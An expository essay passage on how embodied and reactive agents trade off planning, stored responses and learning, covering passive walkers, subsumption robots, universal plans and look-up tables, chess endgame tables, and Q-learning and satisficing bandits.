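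The fielder's brain still has to process what they see, but some tasks need even less. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walked down a gentle slope with no motor and no computer. The slope adds about the same amount of energy at each step, while each footfall removes a fixed fraction of the machine's energy. A machine that is going too fast therefore loses more energy than it gains and slows down, and one that is going too slowly speeds up. If each step loses 30%, about 12% of the extra energy from a push is left after six steps.

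This explains why the speed is stable, but a hard enough shove still knocks such a machine over, and it can't walk uphill. In 2005, Steve Collins and colleagues added small motors so that robots of this type could walk on level ground. One used about as much energy as a person, relative to its weight and the distance it walked. The team estimated that Honda's ASIMO, which controlled its joints much more closely, used more than ten times as much.

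Animals seem to benefit from similar mechanics. Devin Jindrich and Robert Full fixed tiny cannons to the backs of cockroaches and fired them as the insects ran, pushing them sideways. The cockroaches began to recover after about 13 milliseconds, roughly as fast as their quickest known reflexes, so their springy legs probably provided at least part of the correction before their nerves could respond.

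### What a body rules out

A body also limits what an agent can choose. Simon counted an organism's top speed among these limits, alongside its capacity for computing. Inertia is another. If a robot moving at speed *u* takes *τ* seconds to sense an obstacle and decide to brake, and then slows at a rate *a*, it stops after travelling

$$s=u\tau+\frac{u^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the coffee robot can see 1.5 metres past a corner and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If it takes 0.3 seconds to sense and decide, it can safely take the corner at 1.9 metres per second. If it takes a full second, it has to slow down to about 1.2. So a robot that thinks for longer has to drive more slowly, but it can also choose to slow down, which gives it some control over how much time it has to think.

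Thinking uses energy as well as time. A robot computer that draws 50 watts empties a 500-watt-hour battery in ten hours, even if the robot never moves.

The most serious limit is that some actions can't be undone. Guessing quickly and correcting later is a good policy only if the agent will be able to make the corrections. The gaze heuristic works because each stride can correct the last. But a penalty kicked at 28 metres per second covers the 11 metres to the goal in about 0.4 seconds, and the goalkeeper's reaction takes up roughly half of that. Keepers therefore often have to pick a side before they know where the ball is going, and they can't change direction in mid-air.

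### Robots without a central model

Miłkowski notes in *Models of Environment* that Simon himself saw a resemblance between his 1956 account and Grey Walter's simple robots. Simon's picture of simple mechanisms in a complex environment later inspired many others, and *Embodied Functionalism and Inner Complexity* (2016) names the roboticist Rodney Brooks among them.

In the mid-1980s most mobile robots built a model of the room, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. Brooks thought this was slow and fragile. He built robots in layers, each of which connected sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override the output of a lower one, but if the higher layer broke or was too slow, the lower layers kept working and the robot still avoided obstacles.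 The robot didn't need a central model, which could go out of date, because it could look at the room again.

Insects may manage without a central model too. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* describes a simulated ant with a bank of separate memories, each linking a landmark to a walking direction. Another component tracks the direction and distance home. The ant combines these directions in a weighted sum, without an overall map.

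Looking again works only for things that are in view. A coffee robot built like this would turn left after a meeting, meet the crowd and cope with it fairly well, but it would arrive later than a robot that had remembered the meeting and turned right. Brooks's approach is strongest when the relevant information is available at the moment of action, and in many tasks it isn't.

#### Compiling what the designer knows

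Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, wanted reactions as fast as Brooks's but objected to how he divided up the work. They agreed that building one behaviour at a time keeps designers from making things more general than necessary, but it also encourages very specific behaviours that don't combine well. They preferred to separate perception from action, so that several behaviours could use the same information. For example, if five sources of information each had to serve six behaviours, direct wiring would need 30 connections, while a shared store would need 11.

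Their method rests on an exact definition of information. A variable in the machine carries the information that *p* if *p* is true in every state of the world in which the variable has its current value. If only walls can press a robot's bumper switch, "on" carries the information that the robot has hit a wall. If shoes can press it too, "on" carries only the information that the robot has hit a wall or a shoe. The robot doesn't have to store a sentence about walls or reason about one, as long as the designer makes sure that the switch is on only when the robot has hit a wall.

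The designer then writes a goal and a set of rules for breaking it into smaller goals, and a program called Gapps compiles them into a circuit. All the reasoning about goals happens before the robot starts. At run time, the circuit tests a list of conditions in order and outputs the action paired with the first one that is true.

In one of their examples, a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into room 3 and, if possible, not bother people. Usually it can do all three by pushing the block itself. If the block is stuck in a corner, pushing it would mean hitting the wall, so the robot drops its least important goal and asks somebody to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing, and nobody had to foresee this sequence of events.

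Kaelbling and Rosenschein proved that the compiled program is correct, but in a rather weak sense. Every action it recommends has to be consistent with the goal. If the goal is something the robot should achieve, this means only that the goal is still possible after the action. The action doesn't have to bring the robot any closer to the goal, and in some situations the program may recommend no action.

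Where there are too many situations to prepare for, they add an anytime planner that runs alongside the circuit. If the planner has found a route, the robot takes the first step. If it hasn't and time is short, the robot drives toward the room. Otherwise it waits. The planner monitors the facts that its plan depends on and starts again if one of them changes. In a building that changes very often, it might never finish, and the robot would then have only its reflexes.

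### Moving while the model computes

A robot can't always stop while its computer works out the next movement, for example when its arm is halfway through striking a match. In 2025 Kevin Black, Manuel Galliker and Sergey Levine addressed this problem in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. A large neural network controlled their two-armed robot by turning camera images and an instruction into chunks of 50 commands, each covering the next second.

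The network needed just under a tenth of a second to produce a chunk of commands. With the other delays in the system, about six commands had gone by before a new chunk was ready. The robot could wait for each chunk, but this made it slow and jerky. If it kept following the old chunk and then switched to the new one, the two might not fit together. For instance, the old chunk might go left around a cup and the new one right.

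Their method, *real-time chunking*, starts computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. It treats the commands that the robot will use before the next chunk is ready as fixed, and has the network fill in the rest so that the motion continues smoothly. The researchers added up to 0.2 seconds of delay, for a total of more than 0.3 seconds. The robot that paused between chunks got slower as the delay grew, while the one using real-time chunking kept its pace. With the added delay, another common method, which averages overlapping chunks, made the arms shake so much that it triggered the robot's safety stop.

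Real-time chunking makes delay less disruptive but doesn't remove it. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, guided by old information. This is fine for reaching a stationary match, but not for catching a dropped one.

### Prey, predators and clutter

Whether an agent can get by on prepared responses may depend on how far it can see and what is in the way. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, tested this in simulations, with an evolutionary question in mind. Animals can see roughly 100 times further in air than in water, and *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that most things a fish can see are already within striking range. A fish therefore needs a fast escape reflex more than a plan.

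The simulated prey had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, which took at least 14 moves. A predator started at a random place and moved, on average, one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

Some of the prey planned by simulating up to 5,000 future states before every move, enough to look about six moves ahead. Others relied on habit, choosing from a library of routes that had got a planning prey to safety. They picked a route based on how well it had worked before and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

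In the first experiment the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Prey that saw further survived more often if they simulated 1,000 or 5,000 states, but not if they simulated only 100. But habit did about as well as planning at all five ranges. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edges of the grid, and the prey could memorise them.

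In the second experiment the prey could see any distance, except where obstacles blocked its view. Mugan and MacIver measured the clutter by its entropy, which can be converted into the share of squares blocked.

| Clutter (entropy) | Squares blocked | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0–0.3) | 0–5% | No significant difference |
| Medium (0.4–0.6) | 8–15% | Planning clearly better |
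| High (0.7–0.9) | 19–32% | No significant difference |

With few obstacles, the edge routes still worked, and with many, there were few routes to choose from. With a moderate number, the grid had open areas next to closed ones, rather like a savanna, and the prey could hide behind an obstacle or lure the predator to the wrong side of it. The right move depended on where the predator was, so a fixed route often failed. Even there, planning lost its advantage when the researchers cut the prey's sight to five squares or fewer.

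The prey needed to plan only some of the time. Mugan and MacIver built hybrid prey that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones. In patchy surroundings, their survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that always planned, but the *p*-value was 0.09, so a modest difference is still quite possible.

These results may overstate the advantage of planning over habit. The predator waited while the prey was thinking, so the experiment measured the benefit of planning without accounting for the time it takes. The prey also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, which helped the planners. And the habit tested was unusually rigid, a fixed route. A stored rule that specified where to go for each position of the predator might have done much better, but nobody tested one.

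The predator didn't learn either. A real one might learn to expect prey along the edges, which would make a route that had always worked the most dangerous one. In *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017) found that desert rodents with less predictable escape paths are better at evading predators.

### When the setting changes

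All these shortcuts depend on some fact about the surroundings, and the agent usually has no way of checking it. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is normally the sea, but next to a lit road it can be the road. A Gapps circuit has the same weakness. If somebody leaves a box in the corridor, the bumper switch no longer carries the information its designer relied on, but the circuit still acts as if it did.

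Bullock and Todd (1999), in *Made to Measure*, reply that a decision rule is supposed to fit one setting, and that it makes little sense to judge it on problems it will rarely be used for. They imagine two professors who advise students choosing between job offers from pairs of universities. One gives the right advice for 80% of all possible pairs and the other for 70%. The first professor may still be the worse adviser. If the pairs they get wrong make up 60% of the choices that students actually face, their advice is right only 40% of the time. The first professor may also be worse if their mistakes are rare but concentrated in the decisions that matter most.

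That is a good answer as long as the mix of problems stays the same. If it changes, the agent has to adapt, which also takes time and resources. Suppose a delivery robot has one rule that earns 10 points a trip in quiet periods and nothing in busy ones, another that does the reverse, and an all-purpose rule that earns 8 points in either. The robot could switch between the two special rules, but checking for a change would take half a point off every trip, and the robot would need five trips earning nothing to be sure of one. If each period lasts 100 trips, switching earns an average of 9 points a trip, more than the all-purpose rule. If each lasts only 20, switching earns 7, and the all-purpose rule is better. The two approaches earn the same when each period lasts about 33 trips.

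Even a robot that switches well between rules can only use the rules it has. If the building closes a floor and neither rule works any more, checking will show that something is wrong but not what to do about it.

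## Storing answers in advance in a look-up table

A designer could try to prepare the robot by giving it a look-up table with an answer for every situation it might meet. The robot can treat its sensor readings as a string of ones and zeros and use that string as an address in memory. If the table fits in main memory, finding an entry takes less than a millionth of a second, however many entries there are.

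The table takes up space, and the planner has to fill it in advance. Twenty yes-or-no sensors have 1,048,576 possible combinations of readings. At one byte per entry, the table takes up about a megabyte, and a planner that needs one second per entry can fill it in 12 days. With 40 sensors, the table takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, but the planner would need 35,000 years to fill it. Even 12 days may be too long if people rearrange the building every week, because some entries will be wrong before the planner has finished.

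### Ginsberg's counting argument

An ordinary plan starts from one known state. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed specifying only the goal and preparing a reaction for each situation the robot might be in. He called the result a *universal plan*. In one of his examples, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders about and sometimes knocks them over. Wherever the blocks end up, the robot looks up what to do next.

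In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, which makes it a policy. He argued that such a plan would be far too big for a designer to write out explicitly.

Ginsberg did not assume one stored entry per situation. He allowed any circuit of two-input logic gates, which might be much smaller than the plain table. With *n* independent yes-or-no sensors there are 2^*n* situations. If the circuit has *a* outputs, each on or off, it has 2^*a* possible responses to each situation, so the number of different policies is

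$$\left(2^{a}\right)^{2^{n}}$$

To describe a circuit with *g* gates, a designer picks one of 16 types for each gate. The gates have 2*g* inputs between them, and the *a* outputs also need a signal each. Any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors can supply each of these signals, so the number of circuits is at most

$$16^{g}\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

Different policies need different circuits, so *g* must be large enough to allow at least as many circuits as policies. Ginsberg concluded that a policy can be expected to need on the order of 2^*n* gates. Solving for *g* with a single output gives a somewhat lower figure, roughly 2^*n* divided by 2*n*, which still grows exponentially.

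| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed for a typical policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 60 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 31,000 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 3.5 × 10^87 |

A circuit of 31,000 gates is small by modern standards, but nobody could ever build one with 3.5 × 10^87. Choosing actions less precisely doesn't help much, because each circuit in the table already has only one output, which only decides whether to act.

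The calculation assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings determine the right action. It also describes a typical policy out of all possible ones, and the policy for a real task might be much simpler. Ginsberg doubted that it would be, and used Schoppers's example of the baby to explain why. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks over together or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is.

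### Blockhead and the fruitcake problem

Ginsberg's test case was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have 362,880 possible orders even in a single stack, and he thought a universal plan could handle them only if its sensors did much of the computation.

David Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, gave two replies. One was that the count applies to arbitrary functions, in which knowing the right answer for one input doesn't help to find the right answer for the next. The same count would imply that vision is impossible, because seeing would need circuitry exponential in the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure. Their rules exclude many inputs, and an agent can treat many of the others alike.

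Chapman's other reply was that an agent can have memory. Ginsberg's universal plan always gives the same response to the same readings, but Pengi, a program Chapman wrote with Philip Agre to play a video game, kept some information from one moment to the next. A little memory can save a lot of space. For example, a plain table for deciding whether an odd number of 300 switches in a row are on would need 2^300 entries. A robot that moves along the row needs only one bit of memory, which it flips at every switch that is on.

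Chapman then wrote a program, Blockhead, to solve a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies any stack it is shown, and he demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 configurations. Its visual system has a few movable markers, each on one point in the scene. A central circuit of 152 gates moves the markers and receives simple facts about only the marked points, such as the label on a block or whether two markers coincide.

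Blockhead works as follows:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and back up one block, then jumps it to the right until there are no more blocks. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
2. It finds a block with the same label for the copy and puts a second marker there.
3. It moves a third marker up from that block to the top of the pile. If the second and third markers are on different blocks, it puts the top block on the table and repeats this step.
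4. It adds the block it needs to the copy and moves the first marker up one block. If that marker is now over empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise, Blockhead goes back to step 2.

This works in every configuration because most differences between configurations don't affect the next move. When Blockhead clears a pile, for instance, its next move doesn't depend on which blocks are in the pile.

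The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of processing an image. Ginsberg had already criticised Nils Nilsson for solving the fruitcake problem with special sensors, one of which measured how much of the word was finished. Blockhead is less open to this criticism, because finding a labelled object and moving a marker are useful in many tasks. But it also does a fair amount of work between blocks, so it saves space partly by taking more time. Ginsberg's slogan was that an agent must look, think and only then leap, and moving markers arguably involves a little thinking.

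### Keeping only the useful answers

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans on different grounds, describing them as caches, stores of ready-made results that take up space but reduce the average time needed to choose a response. If looking up an answer takes almost no time, planning takes ten seconds and the cache covers 95% of occasions, the average wait is half a second. But the robot still waits ten seconds on the other 5%, which is too slow if those are the emergencies.

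Ginsberg largely accepted this. He said he would not argue against planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies. In his reply to Chapman and Schoppers (1989), he distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

The necessary size of a look-up table depends on how often unusual things happen. With 300 independent sensors that each give an abnormal reading on one occasion in 10,000, a table with 301 entries, one for the normal situation and one for each single exception, covers 99.96% of occasions. If each sensor instead gives an abnormal reading on one occasion in 100, a table that allows for up to three exceptions at once needs 4.5 million entries and covers only 65%.

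A designer can also shrink a plan by using variables. With 45 blocks, the rule "If any block is on top of the one you need, put it on the table" replaces 1,980 rules, one for each ordered pair of blocks. Schoppers found in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) that his plans for *N* blocks grew only as *N*^3 because they used variables, although the number of states grows roughly as *N*^*N*. For 45 blocks, *N*^3 is 91,125 and *N*^*N* is about 10^74.

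Blockhead and Schoppers's plans are good evidence that Ginsberg's count greatly overestimates the size of a policy for stacking blocks. Neither this evidence nor Ginsberg's argument shows whether other tasks have equally compact policies.

### Small, fast and always successful

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some planning problems have no policy that is small, chooses each action quickly and reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. "Small" and "quickly" mean that the policy's size, memory and running time are all polynomial in the size of the problem's description. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of problems, beginning with P and NP, in which each class contains the one before. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some level. Most researchers expect that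 it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

The proof turns 3-SAT formulas into planning problems. The starting state records which clauses are in the formula. The agent can set each variable once, to true or false, and can tick off a clause when one of its variables has the right value. The goal is to tick off every clause, which is possible only if the formula has a solution. For a given number of variables, one policy has to work for every formula. If that policy were small and fast, following it would solve any such formula in polynomial time, and Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't affect the result, because they take longer than polynomial time.

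An agent can easily be fast or small if it doesn't have to be both. A decision tree can choose an action after checking each fact about the world once, but its size is exponential in the number of facts. A small planner can work out a shortest plan, take the first step and then plan again, but each step may take exponential time.

That planner needs to find shortest plans, and Jonsson and Bäckström give an example of what can go wrong if it doesn't. In one version, a robot has to open a door. When the light is on, it plans to switch the light off and then open the door. When the light is off, it plans to switch the light on and then open the door. Either plan would work, but a robot that replans after every step switches the light on and off forever. An agent that accepts good-enough plans therefore has to stick to one for a while, or at least check that each new plan brings it closer to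 the goal.

Jonsson and Bäckström cite a 1994 theorem by Bart Selman that, under a similar assumption about complexity, for some block-stacking goals no small, fast policy always uses the fewest moves. A simple policy can still guarantee a good enough solution, with at most twice the minimum number of moves. It moves every misplaced block to the table, counting any block above a misplaced one as misplaced, and then builds the stacks from the bottom. Each misplaced block has to move at least once in any solution, and under this policy it moves at most twice.

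Choosing at random can also help. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström proved in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that small, fast randomised policies exist for a restricted class of problems that is still PSPACE-complete. In their experiments, neither their randomised planner nor a standard deterministic one was consistently faster.

### Telling a table from a program

A look-up table and a program that computes the answers can give the same outputs on every input tested. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) worked out how to tell them apart if the length of the code is known. A program that adds 1 to a number stays the same length however many numbers people test it on, while a table needs another entry for each new input.

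Harwood's table stores a coded version of every input and output, with shorter codes for strings that appear more often. If it has *m* entries in total, counting inputs and outputs separately, and the *i*-th distinct string appears *n_i* times, its length in bits is at least

$$L_{\min}=\sum_i n_i\log_2\frac{m}{n_i}$$

In Harwood's example, a black box contains a program a million bits long and seems to copy its input and add a thousand zeros. If all the inputs and outputs are different, the formula becomes *m* log₂ *m*, which reaches a million when *m* is about 63,000, or 31,500 input-output pairs. So if the box gives the right output for about 31,500 inputs, it can't be using a table, though it might still be computing a different function that agrees on those inputs. A robot with only two equally common actions would need testing in about 53,000 situations, because each repeated output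 takes up only two bits.

Commenters on the post questioned how much the distinction matters, since almost all real programs mix calculation with look-up. For example, a program might divide the input by ten and look up the remainder in a ten-entry table. Harwood agreed that mixtures are common but counted this one as computing the function, because it works for inputs that nobody has listed.

#### Chess endgames

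Chess was one of Ginsberg's hard cases, because moving one piece by one square can change the best move. But complete tables exist for positions with only a few pieces left. To build one, a program starts from every checkmate and works backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. When it can't mark any more, the remaining positions are draws.

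The most widely used set is the Syzygy tables, which Ronald de Man introduced in 2013 and Bojun Guo extended to seven pieces in 2018. The storage figures below are approximate, and the piece counts include both kings.

| Pieces on the board | Storage |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 17 terabytes |

Adding each of the last two pieces multiplied the storage by more than 100. At that rate, tables for eight pieces would need about two petabytes. The existing tables are also compact, using roughly a third of a bit for each of their 424 trillion or so positions. Under Harwood's formula, the inputs alone would take about 50 bits per position, or 2.6 petabytes in all.

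The Syzygy tables avoid this because they don't list the positions. A chess program uses the squares the pieces are on to calculate where to look. It also has to try out captures before it can rely on some of the entries, and it chooses a move by looking up the position each possible move leads to. By Harwood's definition this isn't a look-up table, although chess players call it one. The commenters were right that the boundary is blurred. Here the calculation around the table saves more than 99% of the space.

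The stored answers can be far too deep to find by searching during a game. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. Earlier in the game, programs still have to search, and they use the tables only when a line of play leaves few enough pieces on the board.

### Are language models tables?

In 2026 several people argued that large language models are more like look-up tables than they appear. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished draft, a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A model should therefore be far better at chess than at chess with slightly altered rules, while a person would be only a little better. A model can also do a rare task that it can break down into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital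 of Bolivia.

A language model can't work by looking up each whole input in a table of stored outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. A model with a trillion parameters stores roughly 10^13 bits.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, more plausibly suggests that a model stores a huge number of short computations and picks among them using features of the problem that it can detect quickly. The post's best evidence is that models facing a hard problem often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to construct a more complicated strategy. We would expect this from a system that retrieves methods, but the pattern is an impression from watching models, and the post doesn't measure it.

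The best objection, which several commenters made, is that short computations can add up to long ones, just as simple logic gates can be combined into a computer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, and later steps can also use internal results from earlier ones, which carry much more information than the tokens do. The post concedes that long chains of reasoning may make the question moot.

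The new 3-SAT algorithms are strong evidence against the simple version of the theory, because nobody had found such an algorithm before, so no training data could have contained one. The models may have put the algorithms together from a long series of familiar steps, as a defender could argue, but if enough familiar steps can produce a result like this, the theory rules out very little.

### When to use a table, and what happens off the list

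A table is the right choice if the agent has to act almost immediately, a manageable number of situations covers nearly everything it will meet, and the answers stay correct long enough to justify the work of finding them. Ginsberg thought that incomplete tables suited tasks like walking or playing a video game, where reacting quickly matters most. The drawback of a table is that an agent with ten spare seconds gets the same answer from it as an agent with none.

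When a situation isn't in the table, the result depends on the table's design. The agent may find no entry, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. A table that shortens its addresses to save space can be more dangerous, because two situations may share an address and the agent may get the answer for the wrong one. Endgame tables have gaps too. The Syzygy tables leave out positions in which a player may still castle, so a chess program has to check whether castling is still possible before it looks up a position.

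The agent can also estimate an answer from the nearest entries. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, point out that this works only if the environment is simple enough between and beyond the listed cases. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 2.25 metres to stop from 3 metres per second. If its table lists only those two stopping distances and it estimates others by drawing a straight line through them, it allows 1.25 metres at 2 metres per second, slightly more than the 1 metre it needs. At 5 metres per second it allows 4.25 metres but needs 6.25, so it hits the obstacle.

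Nilsson suggested a safer table in which one of the actions is "plan". The robot reacts at once in familiar situations and works out an answer in the others. Ginsberg noted that somebody still has to label the situations that call for planning. A default entry of "plan" for unlisted readings covers many of these situations, but it fails when a new situation produces exactly the same readings as an old one.

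## What reinforcement learning and planning cost and where they fail

A look-up table stays wrong until somebody corrects it, but an agent that learns from rewards can correct its own stored values. The best-known method is *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. After taking action *a* in state *s*, the agent receives a reward *r*, sees the next state *s′*, and changes one stored number:

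$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)$$

The reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state is called the *target*. The learning rate α determines how far the stored value moves towards it. Value iteration instead averages the values of every state that might come next, so it needs their probabilities. Van Roy (2025), in *Q-Learning*, describes Q-learning as a variation that avoids computing these averages. The agent uses the state that actually came next, and the averaging happens gradually over many visits.

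### Running the update by hand

Suppose a stored value starts at 0, the target is always 100 and the learning rate is 0.1. The value is 10 after the first visit, 19 after the second and 27.1 after the third. Each visit covers 10% of the remaining distance, so the value has covered 65% of the full distance after ten visits and 90% after 22.

Most targets change as the other stored values they depend on change. Suppose the coffee robot passes three junctions on its way to the lab and always takes the correct turn. It gets 100 points on delivery and nothing before that, with no discounting. The table shows the stored value of the correct turn at each junction.

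| Trips completed | Third junction | Second junction | First junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 65 | 26 | 7 |
| 22 | 90 | 66 | 38 |

On the first trip, only the last turn leads to a reward, so only its value changes. The second junction's value can't change until the third's is above zero, and the first's can't change until the second's is. With ten junctions, the first junction's value takes 97 trips to get halfway to 100, and with fifty it takes about 500.

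The robot can often choose correctly long before its value estimates are accurate, because it only needs to rank the better turn above the worse one. But random variation in the rewards can hide a small difference. At the junction with the crowded corridor, turning left earned either 80 points or 20, averaging 65, while turning right always earned 60. If the robot keeps turning left with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate typically strays about 6 points from 65, which is more than the 5-point gap between the two corridors. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces this to about 2 points, but if the average reward changes, the estimate then needs 230 visits to cover 90% of the distance to the new average.

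Once the agent has learned from all this experience, choosing an action takes almost no computation. A robot with four possible moves compares four numbers, however many steps remain in the task. Q-learning eventually finds the optimal values of any finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. That guarantee assumes the process never changes, and an agent with a very low learning rate is slow to adjust if it does.

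### When stored values are out of date

Suppose the route with ten junctions has worked for years, so all ten stored values are close to 100. The only alternative leaves from the first junction and is worth 60. Then the lab moves, and the old route earns nothing. The robot finds this out at the end of its next trip, but that trip lowers only the tenth value. The lower values spread back to earlier junctions as slowly as the higher ones did, so the robot makes 90 useless trips before the first value drops below 60.

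An improvement can be harder to notice than a loss. If a shortcut opens, the robot finds it only by trying an action that looks worse than its usual one, and trying such actions is risky. In a standard teaching example, an agent walks across a grid beside a cliff and makes a random move one time in ten. Q-learning finds the optimal values, which are those of the shortest path, along the edge. These values are correct only if the agent always makes the best move from then on, but its random moves take it over the edge on roughly a quarter of its attempts. Sarsa, a similar method whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer, safer path and so earns more than Q-learning while the agent is still exploring.

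### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Q-learning also tends to overestimate how good actions are, because its target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate is typically off by 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. The agent uses this inflated number to update its estimate for the previous state, so the error can spread to earlier states.

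Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data would solve such problems. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. Simulated robots had to rearrange eight cubes, solve button puzzles or walk a humanoid body through a large maze. The researchers provided up to a billion recorded steps for each task, a thousand times the usual amount, and removed difficulties such as interpreting camera images. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Using a network with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times larger than the original, improved results on some tasks but didn't solve them.

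To find out why, they built a simpler task that works like a combination lock. It has a line of up to 4,096 states, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning, using a neural network, with a version that adds up the rewards from 64 real steps before relying on a stored value. In a lock with 4,096 states, this shortens the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64.

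Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's values were much further from the truth, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. An agent's values can therefore agree closely with one another and still be badly wrong. Larger networks and slower learning helped little. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some untested combination of settings might still work, but it could require an impractical amount of computation.

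In the robot tasks, adding up rewards over several steps often helped a lot, as did splitting the policy into one part that chose an intermediate goal and another that chose movements to reach it. SHARSA, which did both, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master all of them.

Using longer steps also introduces errors. According to Li, Park and Levine's *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, one-step updates are slow, while simple multi-step updates are faster but biased. If a recorded robot made a good first turn and a bad second one, adding up the rewards from both lowers the estimated value of the first turn. One remedy is to learn the value of a whole chunk of actions, but this can also mislead the agent. Suppose the recorded robot turned left only when it could see that the corridor was clear. The chunk "go forward, then left" would appear to be worth 80 points,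 but a robot that committed to it without looking would sometimes meet the crowd and average only 65.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if an agent learns only from segments of fixed length, a good policy and a bad one can be impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, if two routes earn the same reward for five steps and differ on the sixth, an agent that scores only the first five has no reason to prefer either. The multi-step updates in the combination-lock experiment avoided this problem by adding a stored value for everything after the last step.

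These failures occur in methods that learn from old data by updating one estimate from another, not in reinforcement learning generally. According to *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, most real-world successes of reinforcement learning have come from *on-policy* methods, which learn from actions the current policy has just taken. Reinforcement learning now also trains language models to solve hard problems in mathematics and coding. But an on-policy learner needs fresh experience every time its policy changes, which is practical when a computer can generate that experience and much less practical when each trial is a real trip down a corridor.

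### Learning an action that is good enough

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* that computation usually limits learning in simulations, while data often limits it in real environments. An agent in a real environment therefore has to decide which information is worth getting, and it may not be worth finding out which action is best.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, analyzed settling for a good enough action in *bandit* problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of actions and no choice affects later ones. In their simplest example, each action has a fixed reward, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With a million actions, an agent that has tried a thousand has at most a one in a thousand chance of having found the best. But it needs only about 20 tries on average to find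 an action within 0.05 of the maximum, however many actions there are.

They measured the difference in bits of information. Identifying the best of a million equally promising actions takes about 20 bits, and more as the number of actions grows. Identifying the first action within 0.05 of the maximum takes about 5.7 bits, no matter how many more actions are added.

*Thompson sampling*, a common method, does badly when thousands of actions are untested. The agent draws a plausible value for every action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest. With so many untested actions, one of them nearly always draws a higher value than anything tried so far, so the agent keeps trying new actions instead of repeating the good ones it has found. Russo and Van Roy's *satisficing Thompson sampling* aims for the first action within a chosen tolerance of the maximum. If rewards are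 noisy, the agent tries a new action with a probability equal to its current belief that nothing tried so far is good enough.

The best tolerance depends on how long the agent will use what it learns. With a tolerance of *ε*, the search takes about 1/*ε* tries and loses about half a point on each. After that, the agent loses *ε*/2 on average per choice. With a discount factor of γ, later choices count as much as 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted ones, so the total loss is roughly

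$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

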